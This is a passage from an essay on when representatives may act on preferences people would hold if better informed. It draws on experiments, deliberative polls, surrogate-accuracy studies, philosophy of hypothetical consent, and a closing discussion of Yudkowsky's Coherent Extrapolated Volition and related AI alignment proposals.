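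Participants may also have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. To check this, Allcott and Taubinsky told some of the treatment group about the mercury and the slow warm-up as well, making it harder to guess which bulb the researchers favoured. The effect was about the same. Participants also had widely differing ideas about the purpose of the study, so a wish to please probably explains little of the result.

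A second experiment, in four large shops, had a different result. Research assistants showed a random half of 1,087 customers the energy costs of the bulbs they planned to buy, and this had no clear effect on what they bought. An extra discount of about 63 cents a bulb raised the share who bought fluorescent bulbs by about 10 percentage points, so customers had not simply made up their minds beforehand. Displays in the shops may have already informed everyone. If so, customers' purchases already reflected their informed preferences, and only 38% bought fluorescent bulbs, about half the share in the online experiment.

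The prices, range of bulbs and people in the shops were different. Incandescent bulbs burn out sooner, so people who prefer them shop for bulbs more often and are more likely to end up in a sample of shoppers. A council that questioned people at the riverside about flood protection would have a similar problem. It would have to know that its sample resembled everyone else before applying the sample's choices to them.

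### What a gap of 25 points shows

Suppose Nora's council picks 400 residents at random and asks whether the town should keep the strip of land empty. Half first receive a map showing that houses on the strip would make a barrier impossible. Among residents without the map, 30% choose to keep the land empty, compared with 55% of those with it.

Residents were chosen at random to receive the map, so the 25-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the map would shift opinion across the town. With groups of this size, the true effect is probably between about 16 and 34 points. A majority among informed residents is less certain, because 55% in the sample is consistent with anything from 48% to 62% in the whole town.

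The gap does not show how many people would change their minds, because some may move in the opposite direction. For example, a resident who had assumed the strip was needed for a barrier along the whole seafront might learn from the map that the barrier would protect only the school. The table shows three ways 100 residents could produce the same two percentages.

| | Nobody moves away from the long-term option | Ten move away | Thirty move away |
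|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the land empty with or without the map | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Switch to keeping it empty | 25 | 35 | 55 |
| Switch to building houses | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Build houses with or without the map | 45 | 35 | 15 |

In every column, 30 residents would keep the land empty without the map and 55 would with it, but the number who change their minds ranges from 25 to 85. Nora is one of the 70 who choose houses without the map. If none of the other 30 switch to houses after seeing the map, 25 of the 70 would switch to keeping the land empty, so her chance of being one of them is 36%. If all 30 switch to houses, her chance is 79%. A representative who knew only that support for keeping the land empty rises from 30% to 55% could not tell whether Nora would probably switch.

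By the same arithmetic, information can correct many mistakes without changing the totals. Allcott and Taubinsky show that people can badly misjudge a product even when informing them leaves its market share unchanged. They therefore asked most participants to choose both before and after reading the information, and measured how much each person changed. A group that skipped the first round made almost identical choices in the second, which suggests that the others were not just repeating their first answers to look consistent. Even this design identifies switchers only within the sample, so if Nora had not taken part, her council would still not know what she would do.

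For a vote on the strip, the council may need to know only how many residents would favour each option, because the town either keeps the land empty for everyone or for no one. When people can choose separately, a group average is a poor reason to impose one choice on all of them. In Allcott and Taubinsky's main calculation, a $3 subsidy for fluorescent bulbs made people better off on average, but a ban on incandescent bulbs made them worse off by 44 cents per package sold. Many people still strongly preferred incandescent bulbs after learning about the savings, and the subsidy let them keep buying those bulbs. The ban came out ahead when Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that many buyers were making a further mistake that the information had not corrected. Defending a ban on those grounds requires separate evidence of that mistake.

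### Predicting informed opinion from a survey

Running experiments on the hundreds of issues a government may want to know about would be expensive, but researchers can also estimate informed opinion from existing surveys. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did this with surveys of American voters in 1988 and 1992. The method, which statisticians call imputation, starts with a survey that records people's opinions, their knowledge of politics, and traits such as age, income and party. The researcher models how opinions vary with knowledge among people who share the same traits, then uses the model to predict what each respondent would say if they were as knowledgeable as the best-informed respondents. The average of these predictions is the estimate of informed opinion.

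Althaus found that the public could look more progressive than a fully informed public would on some issues and more conservative on others. The distortion arose partly because some social groups knew more than others. A council therefore cannot guess the informed result on one issue from the result on another.

Imputation assumes that well-informed and poorly informed people with the same recorded traits differ in nothing else that affects their opinions. Suppose the council had sent out no maps, and had found the same 30% and 55% by surveying residents who did not know about the strip and residents who did. The second group might have learned about it at council meetings, which they attended because they already worried about floods. In that case, telling Nora about the strip would not make her as worried about floods as they were.

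Comparing only residents who are equally worried about floods would remove part of the effect the council wants to measure if learning about the strip made some of them worry. The survey cannot show whether the worry or the knowledge came first. The council can avoid this problem by sending maps to a random half of residents.

General political knowledge is also a rough substitute for knowing one's options. Someone who can name every member of the cabinet may not know who owns the strip. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a far more demanding standard from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, which includes the knowledge people would have in retrospect if they could "live out the consequences of each choice". No survey respondent has done that for 2046, so the model has no data on what such people would say.

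*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared imputation with deliberative polling on the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affected opinions in several prominent policy areas. This agreement is reassuring because imputation compares different people, while deliberative polling observes the same people as they learn.

### Letting a sample deliberate

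In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The organisers take the final answers as an estimate of what the whole public would think under similarly good conditions. Deliberative polling comes closer to a wide reflective equilibrium than reading a screen about lightbulbs, because participants have to consider rival arguments as well as facts.

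In September 2021, 962 Americans deliberated online about climate and energy policy, while a separate sample of 661 only answered the questionnaires. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), the participants met in 104 groups on an automated video platform that limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had stayed silent and intervened when someone was uncivil. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 propositions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change.

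Two of the organisers, James Fishkin and Larry Diamond, described the results in *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?* (American Purpose, 2021). Participants answered 62% of the factual questions correctly beforehand and 78% afterwards. The table combines their figures with Tyson and Mendonca's (2021) for the share who agreed that human greenhouse gas emissions raise temperatures.

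| | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 67% | 76% |
| Democrats | 92% | 94% |
| Independents | 62% | 76% |
| Republicans | 35% | 54% |

The views of people who did not deliberate barely changed, so events in the news are unlikely to explain the shift. But the statement in the table is about a fact, and someone can accept it without caring more about the 2040s. Tyson and Mendonca report a similar shift in opinions about obligations to future generations, which bear more directly on premise 3. Republicans also came to support several policies, such as ending emissions from coal, but remained much more doubtful than Democrats about reaching net zero emissions by 2050. After the same discussions, the two parties still disagreed about how quickly to act, perhaps because they had different values or because the deliberation left some of their factual disagreements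 unresolved.

The organisers also choose what participants learn. NORC (2021), the research organisation that recruited the sample, has published the briefing book. Participants read in it that scientists broadly agree on the need for net zero, and were asked to consider how the United States might address climate and energy issues. The book gave arguments for and against each proposal, but one that started from the cost of energy to poor households might have produced different answers without containing a false statement. The council has the same power when it draws its map. It could ask one supporter and one opponent of the barrier to agree on the contents, and test two versions to see whether the result depends on the emphasis.

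Changes of opinion may also fade. In Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, the organisers say that participants return to their old views "to some degree" once they go home. Whether the earlier or later answer is the better guide to an idealised preference depends on why the person's view changed. A resident who has forgotten that houses would rule out the barrier is less informed than she was on the day, so her earlier answer is the better guide. If she remembers everything and has changed her mind after talking to her family, her later answer is better. When the council returns to its sample some months later, it should therefore test what people remember as well as ask for their opinions.

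Most of the public never takes part in the poll. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* cites the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who objects that if deliberation changes participants' opinions a lot, many nonparticipants will disagree with the result and not feel represented by it. The poll may accurately estimate what nonparticipants would prefer if they were informed, but they have not yet had the chance to form those preferences.

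### Asking people whether they doubt their choice

The methods so far estimate what a group would prefer. People's doubts about their own choices may help identify individuals whose choices are poor guides to what they want. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, asked people to choose between restaurant vouchers, some usable immediately and others only later. Participants then said how likely it was that their answers reflected what the later voucher was worth to them. These reports were informative, because people who expressed more doubt also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question twice.

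In one experiment, 153 people chose between earlier and later vouchers, with delays of a week to two months. They could revise their choices after learning that a few academic economists recommended always taking the later voucher. About a third did, nearly all towards more patience. People with some doubt were 16 percentage points more likely to revise than people with none, which implies rates of roughly 36% and 20%. An earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2021), describes people with doubt as twice as likely to follow the advice.

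If impatience were only a matter of taste, doubt should have made no difference, so the result suggests that some impatient choices are mistakes that people partly recognise. But the advice contained no facts about the vouchers, so the revised choices may reflect trust in economists more than better-informed preferences. Some participants may also have revised their choices to please the experimenters. Enke and Graeber point out that this would not affect the comparison as long as doubtful participants were no more eager to please than confident ones. That assumption is questionable, because someone unsure of an answer has less reason to resist a hint.

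People's doubt about a choice also doesn't show whether they were too patient or too impatient, since doubtful people tend to be less patient over short delays but more patient over long ones. A council that found many residents unsure about the 2040s could not conclude that they would give those years more weight if they were more certain. Enke and Graeber tested only advice to be more patient, so it is unknown whether doubtful people would have followed the opposite advice as readily.

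Confidence is an even weaker guide to what people would prefer if they were informed. Ben is sure that he does not want the operation and is right about what he prefers, but Nora was just as sure that the barrier could wait, and she was wrong. A questionnaire about how sure they were would have put them in the same group. To tell them apart, the council would have had to find out what each of them believed.

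## When one may act on preferences a person would have but does not

Suppose the council learned exactly how Nora would vote if she knew about the strip of land. It would still need a reason to treat that hypothetical vote as permission. Under Premise 5, it has such a reason only if Nora, the principal, cannot get the chance to reflect for herself. That condition rules out many cases where officials would find it convenient to decide for people.

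### Who cannot get the chance

An unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion clearly meets the condition. Without it, she will die before anyone can ask her, and she has spent years forming values that her family may be able to describe.

A two-year-old who wants chocolate for dinner cannot reflect on that wish and has no settled values for a parent to consult. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the wish is not a mistake, since chocolate is pleasant and the child cannot yet understand the reasons against it. A parent who asked what the child would want if fully informed would have to imagine someone much older, whose values will depend partly on how the parent raises the child, so the parent has to consider the child's welfare instead.

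Nora is an adult who can read a map, so if the council has time to send her one, it has to do so and let her decide, however sure it is of her answer. If she throws the map away unopened, she has still had the opportunity to decide and turned it down.

Sometimes there is no time to ask people what they prefer. Suppose the owner of the strip tells the council on Monday that he will sell to a housebuilder on Friday. The council cannot inform ten thousand residents and hold a vote in four days. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a similar emergency, in which someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and shares no language with the only bystander. The bystander may hold them back until an interpreter arrives and explains the danger. The council's justification likewise lasts only until it has had time to ask residents. It also can't plead urgency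 if it knew about the sale in January and kept quiet.

Enoch loosely based the bridge on an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill allowed others to stop the person from crossing because nobody wants to fall into a river. If the fall was only a danger and not a certainty, he thought others should warn the person and let them decide whether to risk it. A flood in 2046 is not certain, so on Mill's view the council should do as little as it can before residents have their say.

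### Substituted judgment and its accuracy

Families and doctors make decisions of this kind every day. They may use the standard of substituted judgment and decide as the patient would have decided, or use the best-interests standard and choose whatever would be best for the patient. The standards conflict if an unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions, because she would have refused a transfusion although surviving may be best for her. They also conflict over Ben's knee, if a pain at 65 is as bad for him as a pain now.

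Most American states tell surrogates to use substituted judgment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a 2006 review of how well surrogates do this, covering 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various imagined situations, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

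Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that ignores individual differences. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. On average, then, surrogates who knew the patient did no better than a rule based on opinion surveys. But the rule will be wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, and those patients most need someone who knows them.

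Surrogates also often miss unusual preferences. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment 96% of the time, mainly because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Five patients would have refused it, and surrogates identified only one of them. Surrogates did no better than chance at predicting whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial.

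Later work has not changed the picture much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of scenarios involving dementia and similar conditions, gives a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients. Researchers disagree about whether discussing preferences beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, but the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were clearly more accurate. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, such conversations may only make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know.

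Many surrogates also have aims other than following the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Even patients who state their preferences clearly may not get what they asked for. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records matched patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

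A representative under premise 5 has a harder task than these surrogates, who were predicting answers that patients had already given. The representative has to predict what people would say after learning something they have never considered. Unlike a patient's daughter, a council can inform a random sample of residents and count their votes, but that also takes time.

### Imaginary contracts and real selves

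Even a perfect prediction of what people would prefer might not justify acting on it. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised Rawls, who defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game. But Dworkin thinks this only draws attention to how fair the rule is, and that its fairness is the whole argument for abandoning the hand.

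Dworkin also imagines that on Monday he would have sold a painting for $100, and that on Tuesday he discovers it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This example is consistent with premise 5, under which the court would follow what he wants on Tuesday, when he knows more. The poker game is a more serious problem for the premise. If the council says that Nora would support the barrier because it is a sensible precaution, the council could argue that the barrier is sensible without mentioning her.

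Dworkin makes an exception for a man whom a doctor finds unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, he has lost nothing by not being asked, and the doctor can say so even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions. Nora's case doesn't fit the exception neatly, because she would have said no if the council had asked her on Monday without mentioning the sale.

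In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was more worried about what rulers do with imagined choices. They begin with the reasonable thought that people would pursue some goal, such as public health, if they were less ignorant. Then they claim that everyone has a "real" self that already wants the goal, so forcing it on them is not coercion. This lets them oppress people in the name of freedom. Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce a person for their own good, but he objected to treating what someone would choose if they were different as what they have actually chosen, which he called a "monstrous impersonation".

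A defender of premise 5 can agree with Berlin. The council can tell residents that it bought the land without asking them because it thought they would want it once they heard about the sale. The council would then be admitting that they didn't choose, so they would still be entitled to complain. Berlin's warning should also affect what the council claims to know. Residents can test the claim that they would agree if they knew the strip was for sale, by finding out about the sale and seeing whether they do agree, but they can't disprove the claim that they would agree if they were wiser. Rosati doubted that a fully informed self has authority even over the person it belongs to, and an official who speaks for that self has less.

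### What consent is for

Enoch, who had objected to idealising desires in theories of a person's good, thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes matter. His test is whether it serves the same purpose as actual consent. Hypothetical water, for example, would fail a similar test because it can't quench thirst. Enoch thinks actual consent has two purposes. One is nonalienation, which means people can live according to their deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means they have the last say over certain matters.

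Enoch compares the Christian Scientist with a man who is terrified of needles. Both are unconscious, and both would refuse a transfusion if awake. Enoch thinks that a doctor may treat the man but has a serious reason not to treat the woman, because her faith is central to who she is, while he would like to be rid of his fear. A surrogate who only predicted their answers would miss this difference. A surrogate who asked what they would want if fully rational would also miss it, since Enoch supposes that she would then give up her faith and he would lose his fear.

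This partly supports premise 4, which gives more authority to preferences that people endorse on reflection. But if learning every relevant fact would destroy the woman's faith, following her fully informed preferences would raise the same problem as the novel that turns its readers into egoists.

Enoch also has a reply to the poker game. A patient might consent to a transfusion out of fear of death, love for her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor does not have to know her reason or whether it is a good one. The treatment is permissible because she would consent, whatever her reason. The Christian Scientist may have equally good reasons to go on living, yet her case is different, so those reasons can't be all that matters.

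Sovereignty is different because it depends on the decision a person actually makes, and a decision he would have made cannot replace it. Enoch imagines that his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, and a better-informed Enoch might agree with her. But it is his dinner, so once he insists, she should pass the salt. He thinks politics is largely like this, and that a dictator who ruled in perfect accordance with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictator.

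If Enoch is right, the council can say that buying the strip fits Nora's commitment to children's safety, but not that it has respected her right to a say. The council might answer that a vote based on a false belief isn't really her own. But Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decisions less autonomous. Taylor's view is persuasive about sovereignty at least, because people don't really have the last say if they can lose it whenever they are misinformed.

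### Whether there is anything to find

Infante and colleagues doubt that representatives can always discover what a person would want if that person made no mistakes, because there may be no answer. They criticise economists who practise "preference purification", which treats inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, this assumes that a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person's ordinary psychology.

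Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They ask what would happen if Joe had Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact about food. He would know exactly how cake affects his pleasure and how fruit affects his health. But if nothing in his values settled which mattered more, he could still take whichever was in front without making an error. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit that the cafeteria's manager could serve.

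Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Nora's belief that the barrier can wait is a mistake of this kind. Once she knows the facts, her choice between the barrier and the high street may be more like Joe's choice of lunch. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification needs no inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. That may make the idea of a purified preference defensible, but this method will not always produce a single preference, since Nora could make her attitudes fit together in two ways.

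People may also want others to respect preferences they haven't thought through. In Sugden (2005), *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, another Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. He likes risk when he is unhappy and dislikes it when he is happy, so he may buy in a bad mood and sell in a good one, losing £2 for nothing. An adviser could prevent this by forbidding either the purchase or the sale. Sugden thinks Joe can reasonably reject both rules, because he wanted to buy when he bought and wanted to sell when he sold.

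Joe's attachment to this freedom can be a considered judgment, even though his views on lottery tickets are not. He could therefore keep it in reflective equilibrium, and then premise 5 itself would imply that a representative should let him act on his surface preferences. Infante and colleagues similarly suggest that citizens who know their choices depend on context may still want government officials to respect those choices.

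The argument is weaker for choices that people can't repeat. Joe loses £2 and can buy another ticket tomorrow, but Nora's town can't easily get the strip back. Sugden allows for exceptions and says he might support laws that stop people from making decisions with serious long-term consequences while drunk. But he would support such a law while sober, so it would have his actual agreement. A council that wants to make an exception for the strip should look for similar agreement.

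### Trustees and delegates

Residents may have agreed to something of the kind when they elected the council. A delegate votes as constituents instruct, while a trustee uses their own judgment on the constituents' behalf. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He said he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He also asked how it could make sense for people three hundred miles from the debate to settle a question before hearing the arguments.

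Residents elected councillors to decide for them, just as some patients appoint a surrogate, and this supplies some of the actual consent that Dworkin and Enoch found missing. That consent covers the job and not every decision, so it is strongest for matters that nobody could have raised at the election, such as a sudden offer of land. Councillors who won by promising to rebuild the high street can't claim the same freedom to cancel the project.

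Burke's trustee may support a barrier because he thinks it is right, whereas a representative under premise 5 may do so only if informed residents would. But Burke's voters could remove him. He supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest for his seat when it was clear he would lose. Elections are a less reliable check on decisions about the 2040s. At the next one, residents will have seen the bill for a barrier but not the flood it might prevent, so they are more likely to punish a council for doing too much about 2046 than for doing too little.

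### Conditions for acting

These arguments suggest that a representative may act on preferences people do not yet have under the following conditions.

- **The representative sees better than the principal.** Good intentions and long acquaintance are not enough, as the studies of surrogates show.
- **The representative can name the missing fact.** Residents can then check the claim about what they would want, which protects them against appeals to a "real" self.
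- **The representative cannot tell the principal first.** If there is time to ask, people should have the say that Enoch calls sovereignty.
- **The representative can undo the action.** Predictions about what people would want are often wrong.
- **The principal can later reject it.** A council might be able to sell the land again and still refuse to, so residents need a way to make it sell.

The conditions cannot all be required in every case, because some acts, such as a blood transfusion, cannot be undone. When every option is hard to undo, including doing nothing, the representative should choose the one that leaves the principal most able to decide later. If a patient would die without a transfusion, that option is to give it, because a patient who survives can at least refuse the next one.

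### A pension trustee

Suppose the trustee of a workplace pension finds that many members want their savings in cash because they think cash never falls in value, forgetting inflation. If cash earns 1% a year less than inflation, £10,000 will be worth about £8,200 in today's money after twenty years. If shares earn 3% a year more than inflation, the same sum will be worth about £18,100. The trustee understands the choice better than these members and can identify the fact they are missing, but can also write to them about it. Any member who reads the letter and still wants cash should have it.

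Some members will never reply, and the trustee has to put their money somewhere. Even leaving it in cash is a choice made for them. Since the evidence is that informed members prefer shares, the trustee can reasonably choose shares, as long as anyone can switch. Switching after a crash does not recover the loss. This makes the choice harder to undo for people close to retirement, so the trustee should move their money into something safer. Ben, who cares much less about being 65, may prefer to stop contributing, and he should be able to.

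The trustee must not use members' imagined wishes as a pretext for pursuing other aims. In 1984 the English judge Robert Megarry ruled against union-appointed trustees of the mineworkers' pension fund. They had refused to approve an investment plan unless it excluded new investment abroad and in industries that competed with coal. Megarry held that trustees must set their own views aside and normally seek the best financial return. He added that if every member strongly disapproved of alcohol and tobacco, profits from them might not count as a benefit to the members. English law therefore starts from beneficiaries' best interests, but leaves some room for what they would want when their views are known and shared.

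### The strip and the barrier

The council has until Friday to decide. Suppose the strip costs £500,000 and the barrier £10 million, which is £50 and £1,000 for each of the town's ten thousand residents. If the council buys the strip and residents later want to sell it, the town will lose about £5 per resident.

| | Buy the strip | Start building the barrier | Let the strip go |
|---|---|---|---|
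| Can the council ask residents first? | No, the owner sells on Friday | Yes, once it owns the strip | No, the owner sells on Friday |
| Can it undo the decision? | Yes, for about £5 a resident | No, the money is spent | Only by buying and demolishing houses |
| Can residents reject it later? | Yes, by voting to sell | They can dismiss the council but not recover the money | They can dismiss the council but not recover the land cheaply |

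The council knows about the sale and the residents don't, so it understands their options better than they do and can name the fact they are missing. Buying the strip meets every condition, but starting on the barrier does not, because the council will have plenty of time to ask the residents about that.

Buying would be justified even if the council were a poor judge of what residents want. Suppose it is no better than the average surrogate, so its belief that informed residents would keep the land has a 68% chance of being right. If it buys and is wrong, each resident loses £5. Buying is still the better choice if losing the land would be worse for each resident who wanted it than losing about £2.35. For the barrier, where a mistake costs each resident £1,000, the threshold is about £470.

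After Friday, the council should publish its reasons, send everyone the map and set a date for a vote. If residents study the map and vote to sell the land for housing, the council can no longer claim to be doing what informed residents would want. It could still refuse to sell on the grounds that the pupils of 2046 have a claim of their own, but it would have to defend that as its own judgment, against the wishes of the people who elected it.

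## Proposals for AI systems to act on idealised preferences

Nora's council acts for ten thousand people and can eventually ask them what they want. A much more ambitious proposal would have a single AI system act on the idealised preferences of everyone alive. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the goal of a machine far more intelligent than any human should be to do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He did not want programmers to write down a list of moral principles, because he expected them to get some wrong and leave later generations stuck with the mistakes.

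### What the system would extrapolate

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. To find a volition, the system would model a person's mind, change something in the model and predict what the changed person would choose. In Fred's case, it would only have to correct a false belief, as with Harsanyi's patient who asks for the wrong medicine.

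Other changes go further and alter the character of the idealised person, though in a direction the real person approves of. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he became less hateful, as he hopes to, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

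Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but he would need a long education to accept some other conclusions, and the most distant ones would make no more sense to him than galaxy Joe's mirrors made to Carlsmith. Yudkowsky thought human helpers should stop at conclusions their friend would readily accept, because people predict each other's wishes badly and like to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thought machines needed different precautions, and his proposal allows them to extrapolate further.

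### What "coherent" requires

Some extrapolated wishes would be unpredictable, and others would be contradictory. For example, a person might not want a banana if they get one but complain if they don't. Yudkowsky wanted the system to act where many people have clear, predictable wishes that strongly agree and meet no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%.

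The system would also need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought that chance might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping people today from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

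Where people's wishes differ, the system would leave options open, much as the council does by buying the strip. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, Yudkowsky imagines that nearly everyone wants to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but they disagree about pizza toppings. The system should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the system to fail visibly and safely rather than force an answer.

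Within two days of writing this, he came to think that the rules about how much agreement an action needs might not belong in the first version of the system. That version's main job would be to work out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a different AI.

Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80% of humanity might remain selfish after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the system, because the programmers would then be choosing for everyone. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off but could not edit it. This protection is weak because the minority would depend on one person's willingness to switch the system off. It also does not solve the problem of the prejudiced resident whose views survive reflection.

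The procedure also starts from people who exist today so, as under premise 5, the pupils of 2046 would count only if present people would care about them after reflection. By 2023, Yudkowsky thought unenhanced humans probably should not try to build such a system, even with a long time to deliberate.

### One person's parliament

A system that extrapolates humanity's preferences may first have to extrapolate each individual's, which looks much like asking an ideal advisor. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) asked whether Sobel's objections to such advisors also defeat the one-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal. They noted that a philosopher who defines a person's good as whatever an ideal advisor would recommend needs the definition to work in every case, while Yudkowsky only needs a method for finding out what is good for people. Such a method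 can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

They considered a method based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The system would simulate many versions of Nora, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways. Some would join a parliament, where they could vote and trade votes. If her informed selves at thirty and sixty disagreed, the parliament would resolve the disagreement. No member would have to live through every possible life, so Sobel's objections to that procedure would not apply, but his worry that an ideal self might wish the actual person dead would remain.

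Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that no member could compare all of Nora's possible lives. If most of those lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random would also produce "a vote by the mad". But the choice of members matters even if all are sane. Suppose five of nine members first thought about the flooded school and favour the barrier, while four first thought about who will be responsible in 2046 and favour the high street. The barrier wins by one vote, so whoever designs the parliament may decide the outcome by replacing a single member.

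One response is that Nora should design the process of reflection herself. Yudkowsky's formula partly allows for this, since it has the system extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. On a stronger view, Nora has no settled reflective preference until she has chosen how to reflect, and nobody may attribute to her a preference that her chosen process would reject. That process might be much like ordinary life, with years of reading, arguing and trying things out among other people. A machine might be unable to predict the result without simulating those years in detail, and Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be a person.

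This view protects Nora from an advisor someone else chose. However, she may choose a process badly, and a representative who must act by Friday can't wait for her to finish.

### Whether many people would agree

Yudkowsky had some hope that people's wishes would converge. He thought many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses people would rather not have. He also suggested that hostile wishes tend to cancel out, because groups that hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up.

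Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that people's moral views would converge if they reflected more. People with different moral views agree today that health and wealth are good partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Social pressure also makes people's opinions look more alike than they otherwise would. People have not reflected very much so far, and their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. If there are no moral facts independent of what people care about, there may also be no correct method of reflection to bring their views back together.

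People may also not want to act on the preferences they would have after reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, but they would probably buy the present anyway.

These doubts are strong for Forethought's question of whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of what the future could offer. Even two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences and which kinds of minds to create. Decisions about the 2040s require much less agreement. People with very different ideals can share their first priorities, such as curing easily treatable diseases and, plausibly, keeping a school from flooding. They may still disagree about how much to pay for flood protection, just as Nora's two equilibria differ on the amount.

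People who disagree can also bargain. Forethought points out that trade helps most when people value different things, and gives different rates of pure time preference as one example. Suppose Ann and Ben are each due 10 units of well-being now and 10 in twenty years. Ann counts both equally, while Ben discounts his own future at 9% a year and so counts the later 10 as 1.8. Each gains by their own count if Ben gives Ann all his later units in exchange for 4 of hers now.

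| | Ann receives | Worth to Ann now | Ben receives | Worth to Ben now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 10 now, 10 later | 20 | 10 now, 10 later | 11.8 |
| After the trade | 6 now, 20 later | 26 | 14 now, 0 later | 14 |

Both prefer the result, and neither had to persuade the other about how much the future should count. But Ben will have nothing at 65. If his discounting is a mistake, the trade has made it more harmful, so bargaining doesn't settle which preferences should be followed.

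Bargaining also rewards people who are willing to make threats. In Forethought's example, Alice does not care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. A related problem arises in a version of Bostrom's parliament where a random member becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Arbital credits the objection to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 99% of people want the same good future, worth 1 to them, and the other 1% want to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. An empty future is worth 0. If negotiations fail, the majority's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do slightly better by handing over everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky accepted that this rules out using a random dictator as the fallback.

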